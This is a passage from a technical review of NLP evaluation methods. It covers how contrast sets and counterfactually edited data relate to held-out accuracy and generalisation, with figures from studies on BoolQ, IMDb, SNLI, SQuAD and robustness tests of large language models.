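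It is also unclear why balancing should stop at single words. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give a dataset of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise the four pairs and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing every combination of words would remove this shortcut but leave nothing to learn. They add that readers need default assumptions. Asked who the president of the United States is, a person assumes the question is about the present, though the answer would be different for 2019.

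Combinations of words can also be informative in practice. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, trained simple classifiers on 19 multiple-choice tests, mostly using counts of words and word pairs. On several tests, the classifiers predicted the answers well above chance, although they couldn't do the reasoning the tests were meant to measure. On others, they did no better than guessing. Some language models also scored higher on the items that the classifiers got right, but Pacchiardi and colleagues don't consider this conclusive evidence that the models use the same clues.

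These objections apply more to using the theory to design training data than to using it to check a test. A model should learn that "amazing" usually expresses praise. But if 90% of the test items containing "amazing" are positive, the test can hardly distinguish a model that understands the review from one that only looks for the word. This is true whether or not the clue is legitimate. A contrast set needs enough items in which the usual clue points to the wrong answer, but it doesn't need to make every word uninformative.

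### Mixing label-changing and label-preserving edits

Gardner and colleagues advise editors to change the label in about half of their edits, to keep label changes unrelated to which words they edit, and to monitor artifacts as the data come in. Mixing edits that change the label with edits that keep it also reveals models whose answers never change or change with every edit.

The half-and-half rule is for the edited items alone. If the pivot counts towards the score, as it does in contrast consistency, the balance should include it. For words that stay in place, half of all the items in the set, pivot included, should then have a different label from the pivot. With k edits per pivot, the share of label-changing edits should be

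(k + 1) / (2k),

which is 100% for one edit, 67% for three and 60% for five. A set with a single edit can therefore be balanced, but it can't test whether the model keeps its answer when it should. A pivot with one label-preserving and two label-changing edits does both.

Edits that change the answer and edits that preserve it should also involve the same words where possible. If an editor inserts "not" only to turn "yes" into "no", the word becomes a clue to the answer, and paraphrases that leave negation alone won't remove that clue. The set also needs questions that contain "not" and have the answer "yes". An editor who counts how often each inserted word occurs with each answer would find the problem while there is still time to write more questions.

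## What contrast sets and held-out accuracy each show about generalisation

In 2020, RoBERTa answered 86.1% of BoolQ's original test questions correctly, but only 71.1% of the expert-edited questions in its contrast set. The two scores estimate different things, so we can't treat the lower one as the model's real accuracy. Using a low contrast-set score to predict how the model will perform on other text requires several further assumptions.

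### What each score estimates

Imagine that the people who collected a dataset carried on for ever, with the same instructions and the same sources of text. Call this endless supply of items D. Held-out accuracy estimates the probability that a model f gives the gold label for a random item from D:

P(f(x) = y), with (x, y) drawn from D.

Held-out accuracy does this well, with a margin of error of at most about one point on 10,000 test items. Miller and colleagues divide the difference between a model's scores on an old and a new test into three parts: the effect of choosing models by their scores on the old test, the effect of a change in the kind of data, and chance. Chance has little effect when test sets are large, and results on new Wikipedia questions for SQuAD showed that choosing models this way had hardly any effect. But held-out accuracy doesn't measure how a model performs when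 the data change, because all the test items come from D.

A contrast set measures how often a model agrees with the intended answers at points that an editor chose near some test items. These points are not a random sample of anything a user might ask, so 71.1% is not a forecast for any particular stream of questions. If a share q of a user's questions resembles the edited ones and the rest resemble the originals, then

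accuracy = (1 − q) × original accuracy + q × edited accuracy.

With RoBERTa's BoolQ scores, this gives 85.4% if q is 5% and 78.6% if q is 50%. Neither test shows how large q is.

This unknown share can determine which of two models is better. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares two text classifiers whose training data linked a cue about actors to the label. One, trained ordinarily, scored 87.0% when the cue agreed with the label and 57.4% when it contradicted the label. The other, trained with a method meant to discourage reliance on unstable cues, scored 72.6% and 67.1%. A contrast set that reversed the cue would favour the second classifier, but the first would be more accurate in use unless the cue contradicted the label in more than about 60% of the cases where it appeared.

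If the pivots are a random sample of the test set, contrast consistency estimates the share of items in D for which the model would correctly answer both the item and all of this editor's changed versions of it. The pivots were not always a random sample, since few sentences suited the parsing edits and the DROP pivots seem to have been unusually hard.

### From a low contrast score to poor generalisation

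Gardner and colleagues concluded from the low scores that models "do not completely capture a dataset's intended phenomena". To reach a conclusion about generalisation, the argument needs five premises:

1. The task has an intended answer for each edited item.
2. The held-out items have the same gaps as the training items, so a high score on them does not rule out a shortcut.
3. The gold labels of the edited items are the intended answers.
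4. A wrong answer on an edited item therefore shows that the model's decision boundary is wrong near the pivot.
5. The same kind of error occurs on other inputs that matter.

The intended answer is sometimes a matter of opinion. For example, Li and colleagues labelled their edited sentence pairs by strict logic, so a model that follows everyday usage could fail some of them without misunderstanding the sentences. If readers disagree about an item, failing it shows only that the model's answer differs from one editor's. This is a minor concern for IMDb and PERSPECTRUM, where people who had not written the edits gave the expected answer about as often as they did for the originals.

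A random split almost guarantees that the training and test sets share gaps, but not every comparison involves such a split. Different people wrote the training and test questions in ROPES, and UnifiedQA had never trained on Quoref, so gaps in Quoref's training data could not have affected it. Even when there is a gap, a model may not learn a shortcut, because its pretraining data may include the missing kinds of example. Kaushik and colleagues tentatively give this explanation for why BERT lost less accuracy on edited film reviews than simpler models did.

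Wrong labels lower the edited score, but they would have to be very common to explain a fall of 15 points. Suppose RoBERTa were still right on 86.1% of the edited BoolQ questions and a share e of their labels were wrong. With only two possible answers, it would get credit for its right answers on sound items and its wrong answers on faulty ones, so its measured accuracy would be

0.861(1 − e) + 0.139e.

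This equals 0.711 only if e is about 21%, which is roughly four times the rate of plain errors that Clark and colleagues found among the original questions.

If the label is right, a wrong answer means by definition that the model's decision boundary is misplaced. However, every model that makes mistakes has misplaced boundaries somewhere, and an edited question can be hard for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. To show that a model uses a shortcut, researchers need a pattern in its errors, such as the parser's tendency to keep the same attachment after an edit.

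The last premise is the hardest to defend. An edited question may be one that nobody would ask, and the model's failure on it may be isolated. Or the failure may come from a rule that the model applies everywhere, which would suggest that it will make similar errors on other text. A contrast set alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Why passing proves little

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". A single failure shows that the model's boundary differs from the correct one, but a model that passes may still have a boundary that differs in ways the editor's few questions did not reveal. For example, a model that answers correctly when the editor changes "win a world series" to "play in a world series" may still fail if the editor changes the player's name.

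The same reasoning gives an upper bound. Call a model aligned at a pivot if it is right about every input closer to the pivot than ε. Since the contrast set is part of this neighbourhood, an aligned model always passes it. Therefore

share of pivots where the model is aligned ≤ contrast consistency.

RoBERTa passed 59.0% of the BoolQ sets, so it was aligned at no more than 59.0% of those pivots, and possibly at far fewer.

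The bound holds only if the gold labels are correct, and it applies only to complete alignment. Editors choose changes that matter, and many other nearby questions, such as slight rewordings, are probably easier. A model with 59% consistency might therefore be right on 95% of all questions near the pivots.

Gardner and colleagues also point out that other tests, including the original test set, have the same limitation. This is true when the claim is that a model has mastered the task. But held-out accuracy supports a narrower positive claim, that the model will be right about as often on further items from D. A contrast set score can't support that kind of claim, because the items aren't sampled from a known distribution.

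### Training on edited film reviews

Researchers have tested the last premise mainly with counterfactually augmented data, which is training data supplemented with copies of its items edited to change the correct label. If shortcuts cause both the failures on edited items and errors elsewhere, training that weakens the shortcuts should improve both scores.

Kaushik and colleagues did this with the crowd-edited IMDb reviews, training models on the originals, the edited versions, or both. The table shows accuracy on original and edited test reviews for BERT and for a linear model, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights.

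| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 originals and their edits | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear model trained on original reviews scored 51.0% on the edited ones, about what guessing would give, because the words it relied on gave conflicting evidence. The words with large weights included "romantic" and "lives" for praise, and "horror" and "script" for criticism. The workers had no reason to change such words when they reversed a verdict, so in an edited review these words still point to the old verdict while the new wording points to the new one, and the two roughly cancel out. The model did respond to many edits, since the accuracies imply that its prediction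 changed in at least 31% of the pairs.

The failure also occurs in reverse. A linear model trained on edited reviews scored 91.2% on edited reviews and only 58.3% on originals. In the edited data, words like "horror" occur with the opposite verdict, so the model learns the opposite bias. This result makes it unlikely that the edited reviews are simply more difficult. They may even be unusually easy for a model trained on edits, because crowd workers often inserted obvious words like "great" and "bad".

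Training on both versions largely removes the bias, but a high score on edited reviews could just mean that the model has learned how these workers edit. BERT could tell original from edited reviews 77.3% of the time, so the edits do leave traces. Kaushik and colleagues therefore also tested the models on reviews from Amazon and Yelp and on posts from Twitter. BERT's accuracy rose on all three, although the total number of training reviews was the same:

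| BERT's training reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| 1,700 originals and their edits | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

The edits helped in 14 of 15 comparisons across five types of model and three sources. The exception was a model based on ELMo, an older language model, whose accuracy on Amazon reviews fell from 79.1% to 78.4%. These results support the last premise for sentiment. BERT's accuracy on the original test reviews fell from 90.2% to 88.5%, a difference of about eight reviews that may be due to chance. But someone who chose between the two versions by held-out accuracy would have picked the one that did worse elsewhere.

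We can't conclude that the score on the edited test reviews predicted this improvement, because training on edits by the same workers would probably have raised that score anyway. For a fairer comparison, the next table includes only the five models trained on 3,400 original reviews and no edits, ranked by their average accuracy on the three other sources. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and the Bi-LSTM is a small neural network without pretraining.

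| Model | Original test reviews | Edited reviews | Average on other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.2 | 86.1 | 81.5 |
| ELMo | 82.4 | 61.1 | 76.9 |
| Linear | 85.1 | 54.3 | 72.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.4 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Bi-LSTM | 80.4 | 59.6 | 66.4 |

ELMo and Naive Bayes had the same held-out accuracy, but ELMo did much better on both the edited reviews and the other sources. The Bi-LSTM is a counterexample, since it beat two models on the edited reviews but came last on the other sources. Among these models, accuracy on the edited reviews provided some information that held-out accuracy did not, but it was not a better predictor overall, because each measure put eight of the ten pairs of models in the right order for the other sources. Five models are far too few to establish a rule, and pretraining probably explains why BERT and ELMo did well on everything.

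### Inference data, where the edits did not help

The results for natural language inference were much less encouraging. Kaushik and colleagues had workers change either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs. BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 77.8% on original test pairs and 44.6% on pairs with an edited premise. BERT trained on a set of the same size, made up of about 1,700 originals and their edits, scored 73.5% on the original test pairs and 64.6% on those with an edited premise.

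The edits also weakened the best-known shortcut in SNLI, which is to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Three of the five versions of each pair have the same hypothesis, each with a different label, so the hypothesis is a poor guide to the label. A model that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on the original test pairs after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0% after training on the mixed set.

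If this shortcut were a major cause of errors on other text, the mixed training set should help there too. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested this in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, using RoBERTa and MNLI, whose premises come from ten sources instead of photo captions. They trained RoBERTa 20 times on each of three training sets: the mixed set, an equally large sample of ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. On MNLI, training on the mixed set worked better than training on the originals but no better than training on the ordinary pairs.

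Huang and colleagues suggest that a lack of variety may be the reason. The ordinary pairs contained 60,200 different four-word sequences, the mixed set 42,500 and the originals alone 21,500. An edited pair repeats most of the words of its original, so the model learns less about language in general from it than from a new pair.

On one test, the model trained on the mixed set did worse than the one trained on only the 1,700 originals. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis, which introduces a negation but leaves the label unchanged. Joshi and He later found a similar effect. Accuracy on this test was 57.5% after training on ordinary SNLI pairs and 49.6% after training on edited data, in which negations were even more strongly linked to contradiction.

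MNLI is not an ideal test of whether shortcuts do harm, because its makers used much the same procedure as SNLI's. A shortcut that works on SNLI may also work on MNLI, so a model that stops using it could score lower there. Customers wrote the Amazon and Yelp reviews, rather than paid writers following instructions, which may explain part of the difference between the two tasks. Even so, training on edits raised BERT's accuracy on edited premises by 20 points, while comparable training gave RoBERTa no advantage on new text. A better score on edited items therefore doesn't guarantee better generalisation.

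### Edits that change only some of the relevant features

Joshi and He explain these mixed results with a simple linear model. It builds on *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, in which Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues used a similar model to explain why edits help. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and suppose that each item has three features. Two of them, r₁ and r₂, are genuine evidence for the label. The third, s, is a spurious cue that agrees with the label in the training data. On average, the features r₁, r₂ and s equal μ₁y, μ₂y and μₛy, where μ₁, μ₂ and μₛ are positive numbers.

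An editor now reverses the label of every item by moving r₁ to the opposite side, and leaves r₂ and s alone. In the edited items, r₂ and s therefore point to the wrong label. The average product of label and feature, over originals and edits together, is

- r₁: (μ₁ + μ₁)/2 = μ₁
- r₂: (μ₂ − μ₂)/2 = 0
- s: (μₛ − μₛ)/2 = 0.

A linear model fitted to these data gives no weight to the spurious cue, as intended, but it also gives no weight to r₂, because genuine evidence that nobody edited is indistinguishable from a spurious cue in these data. Joshi and He prove that such a model can do worse on new data than one trained without edits. In their setting this happens, for example, if r₁ carries only a quarter of the genuine evidence.

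Their example is a premise about a lady with two children who are eating a pizza. If workers always change "eating" to "drinking" to reverse the label, a model learns to compare verbs. It may then miss that a hypothesis mentions three children instead of two.

Joshi and He tested this on SNLI by training RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, and comparing it with a model trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. The table shows accuracy on test items with three types of edit.

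| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| With word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| With insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one type of edit improved accuracy on that type but lowered it on the others. Edits that replaced whole phrases were an exception, probably because this category is so broad that it overlaps with the rest. The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, where training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edited question, including from 61.0% to 70.8% on questions with changed quantities.

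With the training set fixed at 1,400 items, accuracy on new text from MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. But the advantage of edited pairs over ordinary ones disappeared once the training set exceeded about 2,000 items, and the advantage also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edits and 59.7% without, whereas RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. A better pretrained model can apparently learn more from the variety of ordinary examples, so it has less to gain from edits.

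The same limitation affects contrast sets used as tests. If an editor only replaces verbs, a model can pass by comparing verbs and ignoring everything else. The upper bound is still correct, but it may be very loose.

For reading comprehension, the benefit of edited training questions depends largely on their price. Khashabi and colleagues compared datasets that would cost the same to produce. Let b be the budget, with the price of a new question as the unit, c the number of questions per set, and r the price of an edit relative to a new question. The budget then pays for

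b / (1 + (c − 1)r)

sets. With b = 1,500, c = 4 and r = 0.6, this is about 535 sets, or 2,140 questions instead of 1,500. At such prices, RoBERTa gained about 9% on the experts' BoolQ contrast sets and 4.5% on yes/no questions from MultiRC, another reading-comprehension dataset. When edits cost as much as new questions, so that both training sets had the same size, sets of edits did about as well as independent questions on two of the three tests.

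Much of the gain thus came from having more questions. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edit and guessed that a new question would cost $0.60, but Joshi and He cite a study that found similar costs for both. The MultiRC test had only 260 questions, so a gain of 4.5 points amounts to about 12 questions. Joshi and He found that adding more edited BoolQ questions eventually made RoBERTa worse on MultiRC, perhaps because the model overfitted to a few types of edit.

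Edits that are good for a contrast set may not be the best ones for training. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-2 to rewrite sentences from film reviews with the opposite verdict, keeping the main things each sentence was about but leaving the model free to change the rest. Training on these loose rewrites gave better results than training on crowd workers' minimal edits in most out-of-domain comparisons, but worse results on test reviews edited by people. Howard and colleagues suspect that the model trained on human edits had an advantage on those reviews because the test edits were similar to the ones it was trained on.

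### Whether held-out accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

By definition, held-out accuracy doesn't measure performance on new kinds of data, but it may still predict it. For models trained on SQuAD, it predicts it very well. Miller and colleagues fitted a straight line to the F1 scores of over 100 models on the original test and on each of their new tests. The R² of each line is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for.

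| New test | R² | Gain per extra point on SQuAD | Average fall, models | Fall, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.97 | 1.02 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 0.90 | 1.19 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 0.89 | 1.36 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

A developer who improved a model's SQuAD score by one point could therefore expect a gain of at least about one point on each of the new sources. High held-out scores could still come from shortcuts, because a strong correlation shows only that the ranking of the models carries over, and all of them may have the same weakness. XLNet and the human readers both scored 95.1 on SQuAD, but on Amazon reviews the humans scored 92.1 and XLNet 81.7. Differences in the types of answer or reasoning explained little of the models' drops in score.

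Models with similar SQuAD scores can also perform differently on other test sets. The variant XLNet-123 scored 94.9 on SQuAD, slightly less than XLNet, but 85.7 on Amazon reviews, four points more. The new tests share SQuAD's procedure, so any shortcuts that came from that procedure would strengthen the correlation between SQuAD scores and scores on the new tests.

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, used a wider range of tests, measuring more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including DROP, school exams and medical articles. Within each group of similarly trained models, the SQuAD score again predicted the average score on the other datasets. Among models with the same SQuAD score, neither design nor size made much difference to that average. Two training methods intended to make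 models more robust did not noticeably help either.

The way models learned the task did matter, because models that received only instructions, or a few examples in the prompt, did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. On SQuAD, the best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher than the best model with examples in its prompt, but the two were about equal on the other datasets. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of training examples for GPT models from 16 to 1,024, the models improved on SQuAD but lost part of their advantage on other data. We would expect this if fine-tuning teaches a model patterns specific to one dataset along with the task.

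Some datasets were exceptions. Fine-tuned models made most of their progress on DROP only after passing about 70 F1 on SQuAD. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, a better SQuAD score brought much smaller gains.

Other language tasks show less regular patterns. *GLUE-X* (2022) reports a linear relation between held-out and out-of-domain scores overall, but it is extremely weak for MRPC and QQP, two paraphrase-recognition tasks. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), the BOSS benchmark showed straight, bent and even V-shaped relations, depending on the task and the model. In a V-shaped relation, out-of-domain scores first fall and then rise as held-out scores increase.

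Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which models that were more accurate on held-out data were less accurate on data from a different distribution. This can happen when a cue has the opposite meaning in the new data, so that relying on it raises held-out accuracy but lowers accuracy on the new data. Their main example is a collection of medical images, and they found similar patterns in four of five further datasets.

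Teney and colleagues also explain why earlier studies missed such cases. Researchers usually compare models of different designs at the end of training, and these tend to behave alike. Teney and colleagues trained many versions of the same classifier, with different random starting points and lengths of training, and used a method that pushes the versions to rely on different features. The inverse relation was clearest among those versions. Researchers who pick the version with the highest held-out accuracy, as is common, may miss the ones that generalise best.

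In the published results reviewed, three natural language inference benchmarks showed an inverse relation, while question-answering tests from the same study showed a positive one. The review attributes this difference to the data having changed much more in the inference tests.

Contrast sets are at the severe end of this range, because an edit that changes the label often leaves a cue in place, and the cue then points to the wrong answer. Models with higher held-out accuracy can therefore do worse on contrast sets, but mostly when the models being compared differ in how much they rely on the cue. Across the five sizes of UnifiedQA, however, accuracy on the original and edited BoolQ questions rose together. Larger models were better at the task in general, and this outweighed any difference in their use of cues.

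A test of what contrast scores add would therefore compare models with equal held-out accuracy. Without this control, a correlation between contrast scores and out-of-domain scores could just mean that some models are better at everything. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) criticises earlier comparisons of models across several out-of-domain tests for lacking such a control. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022) describes a way to control for held-out accuracy in out-of-domain tests. The researchers trained each model on samples of different sizes and interpolated between the results to estimate its out-of-domain score at a given held-out score. The same method would work with contrast scores.

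Out-of-domain accuracy is also an imperfect measure of generalisation, because a shortcut that works on the training data may work on the new source too. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) therefore ranks popular question-answering models separately by out-of-domain score and by reliance on known shortcuts. An edited item in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer can reveal that a model still uses it.

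## Contrast sets and large language models

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues trained each model on thousands of items from a dataset, then tested it on that dataset's contrast sets. Researchers now mostly prompt large language models instead, giving them an instruction and the test item, sometimes with a few solved examples. A prompted model can fail an edited question for different reasons than a fine-tuned one.

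### What changes when a model is prompted

The original argument for contrast sets depended on the training data having the same gaps as the test data. RoBERTa could learn from BoolQ's training questions which words tend to go with "yes". Five solved examples in a prompt are too few to teach a model such patterns, so gaps in BoolQ are unlikely to cause the model's errors. This doesn't apply to a model whose developers trained it on BoolQ's training questions, as the UnifiedQA team openly did. Outsiders often can't check whether a commercial model was trained on these questions.

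Large language models also have far more world knowledge than earlier models, which changes what some edits test. The DROP editors moved the fighting at Cadiz to an earlier date. A 2020 model that then got the order of events wrong had probably followed the order of mention, but a large language model may make the same mistake because it has memorized the real date. In BoolQ, the editors changed the questions and not the passages, so world knowledge is more likely to help, as with the question about George Washington. The BoolQ sets are therefore a weaker test of reading for models with more of this knowledge.

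The form of the answer is another source of errors. A classifier fine-tuned on BoolQ can only choose between two labels, whereas a prompted model writes text, and a program has to find the answer in it. Small changes to the prompt can have large effects. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that one rewording cut the BLOOM model's accuracy on a question-answering test from around 60% to 8.5%.

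### HELM's test of whether answers change

Liang and colleagues' HELM project compared 30 language models under the same conditions, with five solved examples in each prompt. It tested robustness in two ways. In the first test, a program put the text into lower case, changed contractions, misspelled some words and added spaces, none of which should affect the answer. The second tested whether answers change when they should. A program can't easily make edits that change the correct answer, so Liang and colleagues used the experts' contrast sets, which existed for only two of their main datasets, BoolQ and IMDb. They left out the BoolQ edits that keep the original answer. Each item's score is the worst result among its versions, so the measure is close to contrast consistency.

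GLM, a model with 130 billion parameters, was the most accurate on IMDb. Its score fell from 95.6% to 86.9% on the contrast sets, but by only 1.7 points after small automatic changes such as misspellings. Liang and colleagues suggest that testing with such changes may underestimate how fragile models are.

GLM's accuracy on single reviews may have fallen by less than 8.7 points, because a worst-case score counts errors on either version of a review. If the score includes the original review, GLM's accuracy on the edited reviews could be as high as 91.3%. In that case, its accuracy fell by between 4.3 and 8.7 points. BERT, which was trained on film reviews, lost 9.6 points in 2020.

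On BoolQ, every model scored significantly lower on the contrast sets. The most striking drop was for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, which fell from 55% accuracy to 3.6%. On IMDb, a small OpenAI model called babbage had 52% accuracy but scored 8.6% on the contrast sets. Liang and colleagues describe such models as having moderate accuracy but very low robustness.

However, always answering "yes" gets about 62% of the original BoolQ questions right, and guessing gets about half of the IMDb reviews right. These two models had barely learned the tasks. Neither guessing nor repeating one answer passes many contrast sets, so GPT-J's 3.6% is not evidence of a shortcut. GLM's smaller drop is more informative, because GLM could clearly tell positive reviews from negative ones.

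### A test suite for the EU AI Act

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, used the same two contrast sets in a test suite based on the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but does not specify how to measure it. Guldimann and colleagues translated the Act's requirements into tests scored from 0 to 1, but stressed that their suite is not an official audit.

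The score for robustness and predictability averages the results of five tests. Two are the BoolQ and IMDb contrast sets. A third measures how well a model's performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, holds up after paraphrases, spelling errors and changes of dialect. The other two measure inconsistencies between a model's answers. The table shows seven of the eleven models that were evaluated on all five tests, with scores as percentages.

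| Model | MMLU robustness | BoolQ contrast set | IMDb contrast set | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 86.7 | 98.5 | 90 |
| Llama 3-70B | 99 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 77 |
| Yi-34B | 96 | 56.7 | 84.0 | 77 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 96 | 80.0 | 48.0 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 65.0 | 54.5 | 74 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 99 | 35.0 | 47.0 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 98 | 28.3 | 12.0 | 53 |

All eleven models scored between 94 and 100 on the MMLU test, so it hardly separates them. The contrast sets account for almost four fifths of the gap between the average scores of GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral-7B.

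Some of the contrast scores are implausibly low. IMDb has only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would score about 50%. Mistral-7B scored 12%. If it had given a clear verdict on every review, reversing its verdicts would yield 88%. Many of its answers were probably not in the format that the scoring program required. The same problem may have affected GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking* (Zhuo, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reported that an early version of ChatGPT, a closely related model, scored 95.7% on the IMDb contrast set. A developer who relied on the COMPL-AI score could mistake a formatting problem for a lack of robustness.

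The tests also seem to have been small. The BoolQ scores are all multiples of 1/60 and the IMDb scores of 1/200, which suggests 60 and 200 scored items. With 60 items, the margin of error for GPT-4 Turbo's BoolQ score of 86.7% is almost 9 points.

Guldimann and colleagues report plain accuracy, which doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Llama 3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B both scored 80.0% on BoolQ. If the items came in sets of five, one model could get every item wrong in a fifth of the sets, for a consistency of 80%, while the other could get one item wrong in every set, for a consistency of 0%. The first model would have trouble with certain passages, while the second would miss some change in every passage. The suite also gives no separate score for the original questions, so we can't tell how much accuracy either model lost on the edited ones.

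### High scores and leaked answers

Zhuo and colleagues tested the ChatGPT of December 2022 without solved examples, and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, and GLM with five examples each:

| Model | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, contrast set | IMDb, original | IMDb, contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94.9 | 94.2 | 96.0 | 95.7 |
| InstructGPT | 89.8 | 87.3 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| GLM | 79.5 | 68.5 | 95.2 | 92.9 |

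Zhuo and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is still more susceptible to edits that change the meaning than to other changes. But it lost only 0.7 points on BoolQ, which is two or three questions if the test used all 339 edits. Even four years ago, there was little left to measure in a model like ChatGPT with the BoolQ and IMDb sets. GPT-4 Turbo scored 98.5% on IMDb, above the 93.9% that Gardner and colleagues themselves scored on the edited reviews.

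At this level of accuracy, errors in the gold labels matter as much as errors by the model. Three members of the BoolQ team agreed with only 90% of the labels they checked, less than ChatGPT's 94.9%. A model that had seen the answers during training could outscore careful readers, but this comparison doesn't show whether ChatGPT had seen them. The team checked only 110 labels, so their 90% has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points.

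The contrast sets may have leaked into training data, though, because they have been public since 2020 and developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web. Researchers call this contamination. Liang and colleagues wrote that they had only a limited understanding of contamination in the 30 models they tested.

Contamination can make a contrast set look harder or easier, depending on what the model saw in training. Suppose a model can answer 80% of both the original and the edited questions by reading the passage, and every edit changes the answer. If the model has also memorised the original answers for 20% of the passages and gives them whenever it recognises the passage, it will score 84% on the original questions (20% from memory plus 80% of the rest) but only 64% on the edited ones. If it has memorised the edited answers as well, it will score 84% on both. The drop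 is 20 points in the first case and zero in the second, although the model's reading ability is the same.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) offers some evidence against heavy contamination. Models that had memorised the benchmark questions should often succeed on an original and fail on its paraphrases, but the paper reports few such cases. This check would catch a model that needs the exact wording to recall an answer, but not one that recognises the reworded question, because a paraphrase has the same answer as the original. New edits that change the answer would be a better check, as long as nobody publishes them before the test.

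The ceiling is also specific to BoolQ and IMDb. In 2025, o3-mini still failed many of the DROP and CondaQA sets that Gill and colleagues used. Some older sets are therefore still hard enough to test fairly recent models, even if their labels need checking.

### Tests that keep the answer the same

Much of the robustness research of 2025 and 2026 uses only label-preserving edits, which a language model can produce in large numbers without working out new answers. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write about 265,000 paraphrases of questions from six benchmarks, including RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension exams. They tested 34 models and found that scores fell significantly but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. They told GPT-4o mini to preserve the meaning and avoid negations,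 so the test leaves out negation, one of the changes that contrast sets are good at testing.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked at individual questions instead of average scores. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and two automatic checks removed those whose meaning had changed. The researchers tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. They turned off random sampling, so differences between answers had to come from the wording. The table shows the percentage of questions for which a model's answers received at least two different grades.

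| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.7 | 21.0 | 15.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 28.3 | 16.4 | 11.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 35.5 | 25.8 | 16.5 | 12.3 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 47.2 | 39.2 | 31.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 8.2 | 41.1 | 47.6 | 27.1 |

The headline figure of 47% thus comes from very small models. "Conflicting" also has a broad meaning on SimpleQA, where answers are graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen-3 1.7B answered only 1.1% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly, so most of its conflicts were probably between giving a wrong answer and giving none.

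Average accuracy did not show most of this variation. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wording and when Faghih and colleagues took its most common result across all wordings. Yet the two results differed for 23.1% of the questions, with gains on some cancelling out losses on others.

Some conflicts may come from faulty paraphrases. Human judges checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed that the two had the same meaning 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. If 4% of paraphrases were faulty and each question had five paraphrases, about 18% of the questions would have at least one faulty version. But not every fault changes the answer, and Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

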